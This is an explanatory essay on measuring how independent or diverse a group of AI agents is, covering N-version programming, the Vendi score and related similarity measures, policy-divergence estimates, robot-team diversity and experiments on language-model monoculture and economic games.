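On the 500 mathematics problems, the last two uses gave very different results. With 256 attempts per problem, at least one answer was right on 88% of problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%.

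### A precedent in software engineering

Software engineers faced the same question when they used N-version programming to make software more reliable. In this method, several teams separately write programs from one specification, and the system runs them side by side and adopts the majority's output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made them cheap to write.

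Eckhardt and Lee published a model of such systems in 1985. They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that developers might have written. The difficulty of an input is then the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on it. Two programs written separately are independent given the input, so both fail with a probability equal to the difficulty squared. Over all inputs, this gives

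joint failure rate = (average failure rate)² + variance of the difficulty

The two copies above follow the same rule, with 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The variance matters most when failures are rare. Suppose programs fail on 0.07% of inputs on average, but all the failures fall within 1% of the inputs, where each program fails 7% of the time. Two programs then fail together on 49 inputs per million. If their failures were independent across all inputs, they would fail together on only about one input in two million, so the true rate is 100 times higher. Phi is only about 0.07 in this example, so a correlation that looks small can remove most of the protection a second program should give.

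In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random test cases, which differed between programs so that a common test wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

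Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests. Six of the student programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But several programs failed together far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once. If failures had been independent at the average rate of 0.07%, the chance of eight programs failing on the same input at least once in a million inputs would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

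The result caused a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of the method, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had used casual methods, classroom programmers and too little testing. They claimed a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiments, in which identical faults were rare.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed far less often than those in an earlier UCLA study, where the average failure rate was 27%. They acknowledged that the comparison might be unfair, because that study may have used difficult inputs. Their stronger point was that the critics had counted identical faults but hadn't tested whether failures coincided. In their own programs, faults in unrelated parts of the code had often caused failures on the same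 inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines these faults in more detail.

Knight and Leveson's experiment used only one fairly small problem, and they limited their conclusion to it. But a NASA group that included one of their critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This makes it harder to attribute Knight and Leveson's result to their methods.

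Extra versions can still help. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure rate was 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for groups of three, about 17 times lower. If all the programs had failed independently at the average rate, groups of three would have failed on about 0.00015% of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that such results could occur even if the students hadn't copied one another or shared a bad habit. Their programs could be independent given the input and still fail together on hard inputs.

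### Shuffling errors among equally hard items

A permutation test can check whether two agents share more errors than item difficulty explains. The researcher groups items of similar difficulty, for example by the share of other agents that answer each item correctly. A computer then shuffles the second agent's right and wrong scores among the items within each group and counts the items both agents now miss. It repeats this thousands of times. Each shuffle preserves both agents' accuracy in each group but breaks any link between their errors on particular items. If the real count is higher than almost all the shuffled counts, the agents share errors that the grouping doesn't explain.

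For the two copies with 100 easy and 100 hard items, the real count of shared mistakes is 50. Shuffling over all 200 items gives an average of 32, with a standard deviation of about 3.4, so the copies appear to share more mistakes than chance would produce. Shuffling separately within the easy and the hard items gives an average of 50, so there is no sign of shared mistakes beyond those explained by difficulty. A real count of 58 would have been about 3.5 standard deviations above the average of the grouped shuffles, which would be strong evidence of a further common cause.

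The test depends on a good measure of difficulty. If the researcher mistakenly puts 20 of the hard items in the easy group and 20 of the easy items in the hard group, the grouped shuffles give an average of about 38, with a standard deviation of 3. The real count of 50 is almost four standard deviations higher, so the test would indicate shared mistakes when the items only differ in difficulty. Broad groups cause the same problem, because the items within them still differ. Very narrow groups give the test little power. If both agents miss one item in a group of ten, they will miss the same one in a tenth of the shuffles, so a match there is only weak evidence of a shared mistake.

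The opposite error occurs when the measure of difficulty already includes the shared mistakes. Suppose people find 20 items easy, but every language model trained on similar text gets them wrong. If the researcher measures difficulty by how often other models succeed, these items count as hard, and the shared mistakes are attributed to difficulty. If the researcher uses human success rates instead, the items count as easy, and the mistakes show up as an excess of shared errors. For copies of one model, measuring difficulty by the model's own success rate on each item hides the most shared mistakes, because that rate already reflects everything the model tends to get wrong. This also helps explain why Bay and Yearick's within-problem correlation is near zero.

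Goel and colleagues tested whether difficulty could explain why more capable models were more similar. They grouped questions by the share of models that answered them correctly and found that CAPA was almost constant across the groups, rising slightly for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty wasn't a significant cause. But they measured difficulty by the models' own accuracy, so this check can't separate questions that are hard for everyone from those that are hard only for language models.

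An organisation can estimate how often a dangerous clause will get past both a drafter and a reviewer by measuring how often both miss one in a representative set of contracts, without separating shared mistakes from hard questions. The distinction matters when the organisation decides what to change, because a different model may fix a blind spot but won't help with a contract that is ambiguous to every reader.

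## What do the Vendi score and other similarity scores count?

Similarity scores measure how different the agents' outputs are. The best known, the Vendi score, gives an effective number of different outputs. The rule used to rate how similar any two outputs are determines what counts as a difference, and most such rules for text have little to do with whether the agents make the same mistakes.

### Building the Vendi score

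*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) adapts the effective number of species from ecology, replacing the sorting into species with a similarity function. The function assigns each pair of outputs a number, 1 for identical outputs and 0 for outputs with nothing in common. It must be positive semidefinite, which rules out negative eigenvalues in the calculation below. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, meets this condition.

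Suppose three agents each write a memo. Memos 1 and 2 are identical, and memo 3 has nothing in common with them. The similarities form a three-by-three matrix, and dividing it by the number of memos gives:

| | Memo 1 | Memo 2 | Memo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Memo 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Memo 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Applying a matrix to certain patterns of weights just multiplies the pattern by a number, called an eigenvalue. This matrix multiplies (1, 1, 0), which weights the two identical memos equally, by 2/3. It multiplies (0, 0, 1), which weights only the third memo, by 1/3, and (1, −1, 0), the difference between the identical memos, by 0. The eigenvalues are therefore 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Eigenvalues of such a matrix always add up to 1, so they can serve as shares.

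The Shannon entropy of these shares is −(2/3 × ln 2/3 + 1/3 × ln 1/3), or 0.637. The Vendi score is the exponential of this entropy, e^0.637, or 1.89. It is below 2 because the two distinct memos are not equally common. If memo 3 had a similarity of 0.5 to the others instead of 0, the score would be 1.67.

Friedman and Dieng prove that the score equals N when no two outputs have anything in common and 1 when all are identical. They also prove that merging identical outputs into one, with their combined weight, leaves the score unchanged. A group's score can therefore fall as the group grows. If seven more agents write memo 1, the shares become 0.9 and 0.1 and the score drops from 1.89 to 1.38, although the group still has the same two memos.

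### Hill numbers and the order of the score

The Vendi score is one of a family, which Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, derived from Hill's numbers. For species with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the Hill number of order q is

D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

The order q sets how much common species count compared with rare ones. At order 0 every species counts equally, so the result is the number of species. At order 1 the formula divides by zero, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy. At order 2 the result is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is Laakso and Taagepera's effective number of parties. As q approaches infinity, the result approaches one divided by the largest share.

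The table gives the numbers for ten agents assessing a loan, of which five recommend granting it, three recommend granting it with conditions, and two recommend refusing it. It also gives the numbers for the earlier group of seven copies of one model and three of another.

| Order | Five, three and two agents | Seven and three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.72 |
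| Infinity | 2.00 | 1.43 |

Pasarkar and Dieng prove that if outputs are either identical or have nothing in common, the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of outputs are the shares of the different types. The Vendi score of order q replaces the shares in Hill's formula with the eigenvalues, so it also works when outputs are partly similar. At infinite order, it is one divided by the largest eigenvalue.

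The score stays the same or falls as the order rises. Low orders give more weight to rare outputs. One of Pasarkar and Dieng's examples has four kinds of object, some of them rare. Its score of order 1 is about 3, and lower orders give scores closer to 4. But low orders also respond to small variations among outputs of the same kind, which can hide the effect of a rare kind. When Pasarkar and Dieng removed a rare shape, about 1% of the samples, from simulations of a small molecule, the scores of order 0.5 and 1 changed noticeably, but the scores at very low and very high orders hardly changed.

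Vendi scores of different orders can move in opposite directions. Nielsen and colleagues computed the scores for coronavirus sequences from the United Kingdom. When a new variant took over, the score of order 0.1 fell because the new variant had little internal variety. Scores of high order rose sharply because two distinct variants were circulating at once. Anyone who reports a Vendi score should therefore also report its order.

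Pasarkar and Dieng recommend the infinite-order Vendi score for detecting duplicates. Duplicates raise the largest eigenvalue, so they should lower this score. But Pasarkar and Dieng interpret high scores as a sign of duplication. Among the image generators they examined, those with higher scores showed more signs of having memorised their training images. Their interpretation conflicts with the formula, and the correlation may have another cause.

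### The same nine agents, counted four ways

The choice of order matters most when outputs are all moderately similar. Suppose every pair among nine agents has an error correlation of 0.391. This is the mean correlation that gives the Kish value of 2.18 for Kohli's nine judges. The correlation matrix is positive semidefinite, so it can serve as the similarity matrix.

After division by nine, the largest eigenvalue is (1 + 8 × 0.391)/9, or 0.459. It belongs to the pattern that all nine agents share. The other eight eigenvalues are each (1 − 0.391)/9, or 0.068. The first row of the next table gives the resulting scores, and the other rows give the scores for larger groups with the same correlation.

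| Number of agents | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 31 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 131 | 6.5 | 2.6 |

The score of infinite order is N divided by the largest eigenvalue of the original matrix, before it is divided by N. Kohli used this eigenvalue method. The score equals the Kish value here because all the correlations are equal and positive.

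At order 2, the Vendi score is the Kish formula with each correlation squared. Squaring 0.391 gives 0.153, so the score is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.153), or 4.0. Its ceiling is 1/0.153, or 6.5, compared with 1/0.391, or 2.6, for the Kish formula. Order 2 and the Kish formula both give 1.72 for the seven and three copies because squaring leaves zeros and ones unchanged.

The order-1 score has no upper limit. Each new agent adds a small eigenvalue, and together these make up 54% of the total for nine agents and approach 61% as the group grows, spread over more and more eigenvalues. The score of 131 for a thousand agents is a reasonable measure of how much varied material they produce, which may be what a company wants from agents that brainstorm product names. It would be badly misleading as a measure of how much their average or their vote can be trusted. The shared pattern limits the accuracy of an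 average, and the correct number for an average is 2.6.

The two measures also differ when correlations are negative. For two agents whose errors correlate at −0.25, the Kish formula gives 2.67, but no Vendi score can exceed N, and the score of infinite order is only 1.6. The eigenvalues for two agents depend on the strength of their correlation, not its sign, so two agents that always did the opposite of each other would count as one.

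### Simpler relatives

A simpler measure, and the most common similarity score for text, is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs, often reported as a mean distance (one minus the similarity). Replacing the mean correlation in the Kish formula with this mean similarity gives an effective number. For the memos, that number has no connection to the variance of an average, but it is on the same scale as the other measures.

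Two groups of outputs can have the same mean pairwise similarity but vary in different ways. Suppose four agents each write a memo on a loan application. Two memos have a similarity of 1 if they share both the recommendation and the main reason, 0.5 if they share only one of these, and 0 if they share neither. In the first group, two memos recommend granting the loan because of the applicant's income, and two recommend refusing it because of the collateral. In the second, the four memos cover all four combinations of recommendation and reason. The mean similarity, counting each memo's similarity to itself, is 0.5 in both groups, so the Kish formula gives an effective number of 2 for both. The Vendi score of order 1 is 2 for the first group and 2.83 for the second.

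Friedman and Dieng found an example in chemistry, where researchers use the mean distance between molecules to judge programs that propose new ones. In samples of 2,500 molecules, one program had a mean distance of 0.871, higher than the 0.855 for real molecules, but its Vendi score was only 251, compared with 404 for the real ones. The program had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. Pairs within those clusters barely affect the mean because they make up so few of the three million pairs.

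In ecology, *Measuring diversity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) had already combined the shares of species and the similarities between them in a single formula, which includes Shannon's and Simpson's indices and the plain number of species as special cases. The formula first computes each species' average similarity to the whole community, including itself. At order 1, the diversity is the exponential of the share-weighted average of −ln(that similarity).

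For the three memos, the average similarities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the result is again 1.89. But for the nine agents, each agent's average similarity is 0.459, so the formula gives 2.18 at every order. It also gives 2 for both groups of four memos. Friedman and Dieng regard its failure to tell such groups apart as a weakness. But as an estimate of how much averaging will help, 2.18 is more accurate for the nine agents than 6.1.

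When outputs are short answers, the simplest related measure is the effective number of distinct answers, which is the Hill number of order 1 for the shares of agents giving each answer. It equals the Vendi score when similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 for any other. For the ten loan agents it is 2.80, or 1.65 if the bank counts "grant" and "grant with conditions" as the same answer. Nielsen and colleagues had the same problem with viruses, because two official classification systems gave different levels of diversity and different trends.

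Answer entropy can't count agents, because there can't be more distinct answers than options. On a yes-or-no question, a thousand fully independent agents score at most 2, and the same limit applies to a thousand copies that each say yes with 50% probability.

To count agents, a researcher can measure the similarity of two agents as the share of items, out of many, on which they give the same answer. But this share is high for any two accurate agents. The earlier pair, with independent errors and 90% accuracy on ten-option items, agrees on 81% of them, so its Vendi score is only 1.37.

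### What the embedding adds

For longer texts, the similarity usually comes from embeddings, so the score depends on which texts the embedding model treats as similar. Friedman and Dieng found that five-star Amazon product reviews were the most diverse when they measured similarity by shared words and phrases, but the least diverse when they used an embedding model trained to compare meanings, perhaps because these reviews all express the same strong sentiment. A set of cat photographs scored 15.1 using an image-recognition model and 4.6 using a comparison of pixels.

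Differences in wording can produce a high score even when the content is the same. Friedman and Dieng scored five captions written by different people for the same photograph, using overlap in words and phrases as the similarity. The average score was 4.88 out of 5, meaning the captions counted as almost completely different outputs. Five captions from an image-captioning model with a standard way of generating text scored only about three.

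The opposite happens when all the texts have the same topic and format. Ten loan memos with a cosine similarity of 0.9 between every pair have a Vendi score of 1.65, even if five recommend granting the loan and five recommend refusing it. If the similarity between every pair is 0.5 because the agents write in different styles, the score is 5.35, even if all ten make the same recommendation for the same reason. Friedman and Dieng warn that every set looks diverse if the similarity function is too sensitive, and uniform if it isn't sensitive enough.

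### Sample size

The score also depends on the number of outputs. Ten outputs can't score more than 10, so a score of 8 for ten agents isn't comparable to a score of 12 for a thousand. Nielsen and colleagues had between a few hundred and tens of thousands of virus sequences per week, so they computed scores on subsets of 100 and averaged over several subsets when they had enough data. The same procedure works for groups of agents of different sizes.

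Small samples tend to understate diversity. According to Friedman and Dieng, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of outputs n grows, but *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) qualifies this result. It shows that fewer than 10,000 outputs are enough if the similarity function uses a limited number of features. Cosine similarity between embeddings meets this condition because an embedding has a fixed length. A Gaussian function, in which similarity falls off with the squared distance between two outputs, in effect uses infinitely many features. In the paper's experiments, the score did not settle at its true value with this function.

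A fixed embedding length also limits the score. If each embedding has 384 numbers, at most 384 eigenvalues can be nonzero, so no group can score above 384. If the similarities came from such embeddings, the growth at order 1 in the table for the nine agents would eventually stop.

### A benchmark of 21 measures

Researchers have proposed many other scores based on embeddings, but until recently nobody had compared them systematically. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21 of them into four families. Distance-based measures, such as the mean pairwise distance, combine the distances between outputs. Geometry-based measures describe the space the outputs occupy, such as its volume. Distribution-based measures, including the Vendi score, describe how evenly the outputs are spread. Graph-based measures first connect the outputs in a network. One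 of them, Graph Entropy, converts each output's distances to all the others into shares of their total, then sums the entropies of these shares over all outputs.

Su and colleagues tested whether each measure could put datasets in the right order of diversity. They varied three things separately:

| Component | Meaning | How the datasets varied |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | How many categories there are | From 10 to 50 categories |
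| Balance | How evenly items are spread over the categories | From an even spread to half of all items in one category |
| Disparity | How different the categories are | 50 categories from 10 to 50 broader groups |

Each test used five datasets of 10,000 items, and Su and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds. They ran all the tests on simulated points, whose structure they controlled exactly, and on sentences from Wikipedia, using article topics as categories. The result for each measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure orders all five datasets correctly and −1 if it reverses their order.

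On the simulated points, six of the measures, including the Vendi score of order 1, averaged at least 0.9 on all three components, with little variation between seeds. None did so on the Wikipedia sentences, where Graph Entropy averaged 0.88 over the three components and the Vendi score 0.77. The mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, scored roughly half as high there as on the simulated points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Disparity was the hardest component to capture on both kinds of data. No measure responded to just one component, so a change in a score doesn't reveal which component changed.

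The test may account for part of the drop on real sentences. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% had no clear link to their supposed topic. The rate didn't differ much between more and less diverse datasets, so these sentences probably made the task harder without favouring any particular order.

The embedding model also affected the results. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, mean pairwise distance did poorly on both variety and balance, but with E5 it did well on balance and still poorly on variety. Graph Entropy's correlation on disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with the larger Qwen3 model. When Su and colleagues used an embedding model built to capture writing style, none of the measures reliably detected differences in topic.

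They recommend Graph Entropy for general use, followed by the Vendi score of order 1, which takes much less computation. The Vendi score is better for counting agents, because Graph Entropy is a sum that grows with the number of outputs and isn't an effective number. Graph Entropy could show that one group of ten agents is more diverse than another group of ten, but not the effective number of agents in either group.

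The benchmark considers only how a measure orders the datasets, not whether a score of 6 corresponds to six different outputs, so a measure can do well in it and still give a poor count. DCScore, which did well on the simulated points, calculates how distinguishable each output is from all the others and adds up the results. It is supposed to range from 1 for identical outputs to N for N completely different ones. With the setting that Su and colleagues used, nine outputs with nothing in common would score only 2.3, and nine outputs with a pairwise similarity of 0.391 would score 1.7. A tenfold change in one parameter would raise the second score to 8.8 without changing the order of the two groups, so the number itself is arbitrary.

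The tests also used thousands of single sentences, whereas a group of agents may produce ten long memos. Su and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for longer texts.

### Correctness and decisions

A high similarity-based score doesn't show that a group's mistakes are independent. Friedman and Dieng point out that random noise gets a high Vendi score and advise pairing the score with a measure of quality. Ten agents that write nonsense would score higher than ten competent loan officers. Even when the memos are sensible, the ten in different styles, which score 5.35, could all misread the applicant's income in the same way. The ten similar memos, which score 1.65, could contain errors on entirely different applicants. K*, which researchers have applied to agents with different persona prompts, is a Vendi score with cosine similarity, so the same caution applies.

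The problem comes from the similarity function rather than the Vendi formula, which accepts any suitable one. If the similarities are error correlations, the score of infinite order equals the Kish value for the nine agents, so it measures shared mistakes. But the organisation would need to know the right answers to compute it, and the main reason for using embeddings was that they don't require those answers.

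Decisions also need their own similarity function, because two memos can be almost identical except for the word "grant" or "refuse". Comparing the final recommendations only partly solves this, since copies with the same policy can give different recommendations by chance.

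## How is difference measured when a decision has no right answer?

When nobody can say which decision is correct, researchers can compare the agents' policies, meaning how likely each agent is to choose each action. From these probabilities, they can calculate the distance between two agents or the effective number of policies in a group.

### The distance between two policies

Suppose two agents assess the same doubtful loan application many times.

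| | Grant | Grant with conditions | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Agent 2 | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities for each action, which here is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that have no action in common. The raw disagreement rate can be high even when the distance is 0. For example, two copies of Agent 1 would make different choices 54% of the time.

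Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the same policies using entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. Entropy is measured in bits when logarithms are to base 2, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The two agents' pooled choices are 50%, 30% and 20%, with an entropy of 1.485 bits. The agents' own entropies average 1.433 bits. The divergence is the pooled entropy minus this average, about 0.05 bits. For two agents, it ranges from 0 to 1. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance.

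### The effective number of policies

The same subtraction works for a group of any size:

divergence = entropy of the pooled choices − mean entropy of each agent's own choices

The pooled entropy is an observer's uncertainty about an action when they don't know which agent took it. The mean entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once they know the agent. The difference is the information that an agent's identity gives about its action. Mutual information is symmetric, so the difference is also the information that an action gives about which agent took it.

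Raising 2 to the power of the divergence gives the effective number of distinct policies. Suppose that in each of two groups, four agents choose between A and B. In the random group, each agent picks A or B with equal probability. In the split group, two agents always pick A and two always pick B.

| | Random group | Split group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled choices | 50% A, 50% B | 50% A, 50% B |
| Entropy of the pooled choices | 1 bit | 1 bit |
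| Mean entropy of each agent's choices | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Divergence | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Effective number of policies | 1 | 2 |

The pooled choices look the same in both groups. But an observer who sees an A from the split group can rule out two of the four agents, while an A from the random group gives no information about who chose it.

Ecologists divide up the diversity of a region in a similar way. Pasarkar and Dieng describe gamma diversity as the total for the region, alpha diversity as the diversity at single sites, and beta diversity as the differentiation among sites. In both groups, the agents' pooled choices have an effective number of actions of 2. Dividing this by the effective number for a typical agent (2 in the random group and 1 in the split group) gives the effective number of policies.

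In a single situation, this number can't exceed the number of available actions, so a thousand loan agents with three options count as at most three distinct policies. Researchers can average the divergence over many situations before converting it, but the average misses some differences. Suppose four agents face two decisions and choose A and A, A and B, B and A, and B and B. Two agents choose each option in each decision, so the average gives 2, although all four policies differ. Treating each pair of choices as a single action gives 4. This joint count can overstate small differences, because over enough situations it approaches the full number of agents even if their probabilities differ by only one percentage point.

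### Why each agent must decide more than once

Researchers can't observe an agent's policy directly, so they estimate it from repeated runs on the same decision. Each run must start without any memory of the others. A single run per agent isn't enough, because an agent that has chosen only once appears perfectly consistent, with an entropy of 0. With one run each, the random group's choices have a 37.5% chance of falling two and two, and the calculation then gives 2, the same as for the split group.

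More repeats reduce this upward bias but do not remove it. The next table shows the average result for the random group, whose true divergence is 0.

| Repeats per agent | Average estimated divergence | Converted to an effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 bits | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.40 bits | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.13 bits | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.06 bits | 1.04 |
| 50 | 0.01 bits | 1.01 |

The bias grows with the number of actions. If a thousand identical copies each choose at random among ten actions ten times, the measured effective number is about 1.7 instead of 1. Researchers can estimate the bias by shuffling the choices among the agents many times and averaging the recalculated divergences, then subtract that average from the original divergence.

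Agreement rates largely avoid the problem. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often two independent runs give the same answer. When both runs come from the same model, their formula never pairs an answer with itself, which would inflate the agreement. If w is the average agreement between two runs of the same agent, and b is the average agreement between runs of different agents, the effective number of policies at order 2 is

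N / [1 + (N − 1) × b/w]

This is the Kish formula with b/w in place of the correlation. In the random group, w and b are both 0.5, so the result is 1. In the split group, w is 1 and b is 1/3 (two of the six pairs agree), so the result is 2. Two repeats per agent are enough to estimate w, but the estimate will be noisy.

### Measures from robotics

Researchers who train teams of robots also needed to measure difference, because a team can learn to divide the work or end up with every robot doing the same thing. *Hierarchic Social Entropy* (Balch, 2000) proposed two measures, including simple social entropy, which groups robots with identical policies into classes and is the Shannon entropy of the class sizes.

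Balch measured the entropy of simulated soccer teams of four robots that learned by playing against a fixed opponent. When each robot received its own reward for scoring, all ten teams converged on four identical forwards, with an entropy of 0, and lost by an average score of 6 to 4. When the whole team shared each reward, the robots settled into roles as forwards, goalkeepers and "mid-backs". These teams had an entropy of 1.5 bits, which converts to 2.8 effective policies, and won by an average score of 6 to 4.

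With more complex policies, nearly every robot differs slightly from every other, so each forms its own class and the entropy is always at its maximum. Balch's hierarchic social entropy solves this by measuring the difference between each pair of robots on a scale from 0 to 1. It then groups robots whose differences are no larger than a threshold, calculates the entropy of the groups, and adds up the results as the threshold rises from 0 to 1.

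Suppose two robots differ by 0.2 and a third differs from both by 0.4. Balch's measure groups robots whose differences fall within a threshold, then adds up the entropy of the groups over all thresholds. Below a threshold of 0.2 there are three groups, with an entropy of 1.585 bits. Between 0.2 and 0.4 there are two, with 0.918 bits, and above 0.4 there is only one, with zero. The total is 0.2 × 1.585 + 0.2 × 0.918, or 0.50. If the third robot differed by 0.8 instead, the total would be 0.87. The measure reflects how much the robots differ, but the result is no longer an effective number. It also assumes fixed policies without randomness, so it doesn't apply to most language-model agents unless researchers first replace Balch's comparison of actions with a distance between probabilities.

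In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) measure the difference between robots that choose their actions at random from learned probabilities. For each observation, they calculate the Wasserstein distance between two robots' probabilities, which is how far probability must be moved, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation, this distance depends on how far apart the actions are. For example, an agent that offers a loan at 5% interest is closer to one that offers 5.1% than to one that offers 9%. The researchers average the distance over observations collected while the robots carry out their task, then over all pairs of robots to get System Neural Diversity.

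The measures move further apart as a team grows. In the next table, each agent sticks to one action, any two different actions are a distance of 1 apart, and the agents are spread evenly over the actions.

| Group | Effective number of policies | Social entropy | System Neural Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, 2 actions | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 8 agents, 2 actions | 2 | 1 bit | 0.57 |
| 4 agents, 4 actions | 4 | 2 bits | 1 |
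| 8 agents, 8 actions | 8 | 3 bits | 1 |

System Neural Diversity falls when a group adds agents that duplicate existing ones, and stays the same when it adds agents that are as different from the rest as the rest are from each other. Bettini and colleagues confirmed both properties in simulations where robots moved towards assigned goals. With one goal per robot, the measure stayed between about 1.4 and 1.5 as the team grew from two robots to eight, while hierarchic social entropy rose from 1.51 to 5.21. With only two goals, System Neural Diversity fell from 1.49 to 0.81. It is useful for comparing the typical difference between agents in groups of different sizes, but it can't be used to count the policies in a group.

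Another experiment by Bettini and colleagues shows that similar results don't imply similar policies. Two robots had to carry an unevenly loaded bar through a gap. Teams with separate policies had much higher System Neural Diversity than teams with one shared policy, but both earned the same reward. The teams with separate policies coped better when the researchers added noise to the robots' observations.

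The Vendi score can also count policies, given a suitable similarity function. In *VendiRL*, Lintunen (2025) calculated the "effective number of unique skills" for a simulated agent with eight skills, each a policy for one goal. Similarity was the overlap between the paths the skills produced. The score was 2.6 before training, when the agent moved at random, and 7.6 afterwards.

### Experiments with language models

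Ballestero and colleagues tested 16 language models on 12 requests with no right answer, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. Each request had three versions. One asked only for an answer, one promised a reward for matching another language model's answer, and one promised a reward for differing from it. Each model answered every version 50 times, with no memory between runs, for a total of 28,800 responses. The last column is only approximate because it applies the formula for the effective number to their averages.

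| Instruction | Agreement, same model | Agreement, different models | Effective number of policies among 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 58% | 37% | 1.5 |
| Match the other model | 72% | 53% | 1.3 |
| Differ from the other model | 27% | 9% | 2.7 |

Relative to each model's own randomness, the 16 models' answers were about as uniform as those of one or two distinct policies. Telling the models to differ raised this effective number of policies, but part of the drop in agreement came from each model varying its own answers more. Models also differed greatly in how well they followed the instruction. When told to avoid a match, Google's Gemma 3 27B still agreed with itself 93% of the time, while OpenAI's o4-mini did so only 14%.

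Most of this uniformity arose even though the models could produce other valid answers. When Ballestero and colleagues asked the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, a model agreed with itself only 12% of the time. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, had a smaller effect. The lowest setting increased agreement significantly, but the highest didn't reduce it significantly. Raising the temperature makes each agent less predictable but doesn't give the agents different policies.

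They also gave 14 of the models 50 personas each, based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of human participants. Agreement fell towards the human level. But each persona answered each version of a request only once, so the results can't show whether the personas had different preferences or shared one policy and varied by chance.

Economic games offer decisions with higher stakes. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, many repeated for ten rounds. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain more by defecting while the other cooperates. The models behaved similarly in competitive games such as auctions and differed most in games that reward cooperation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5%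 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The two models faced different opponents, so this 48-fold gap may not come only from their policies. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 models that played each other as well as fixed strategies, with five trials per combination. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine that played only fixed strategies, with one trial each. The trial counts are also inconsistent, since the 16-model design alone reportedly produced 54,560 trials, more than the stated total of 51,906. But models that faced the same opponents also differed widely. In the 16-model design, Google's Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time.

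Affonso also calculated Jensen-Shannon distances between the models' choices in each game, using Laplace smoothing, which normally adds one to the count for every action. Smoothing prevents zero probabilities for actions that a model happened not to choose, but it can greatly understate differences in small samples. If one agent chooses A ten times and another chooses B ten times, their divergence after smoothing is 0.59 bits instead of 1.

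*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) compared DeepSeek and GPT models in a simulated supply chain. Performance differed significantly in 9 of 12 conditions, but not among the most capable models. It varied less among the DeepSeek models. The paper suggests that the choice between top models may matter less. But agents can perform equally well with different policies, as the robots with the uneven bar showed.

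### Choosing the situations

The result depends heavily on which decisions the researchers gave the agents. Affonso's cooperation rates, broken down by situation, show this clearly. The distances and effective numbers below follow from those rates, which are averages over several games and opponents.

| Models | Situation | Cooperation rates | Total variation distance | Effective number of policies |
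|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash | Opponent has just defected | 1.0% and 0.3% | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash | Opponent has just cooperated | 2.1% and 83.6% | 0.82 | 1.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro | First round of ten | 99–100% and 86.9% | About 0.13 | About 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro | Last round of ten | 56.9% and 0% | 0.57 | 1.29 |

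GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash would look the same in a test with hostile opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro nearly always start by cooperating, and differ sharply only in the last round, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. An organisation would therefore learn little about how these two models end a negotiation if it tested them only on the opening.

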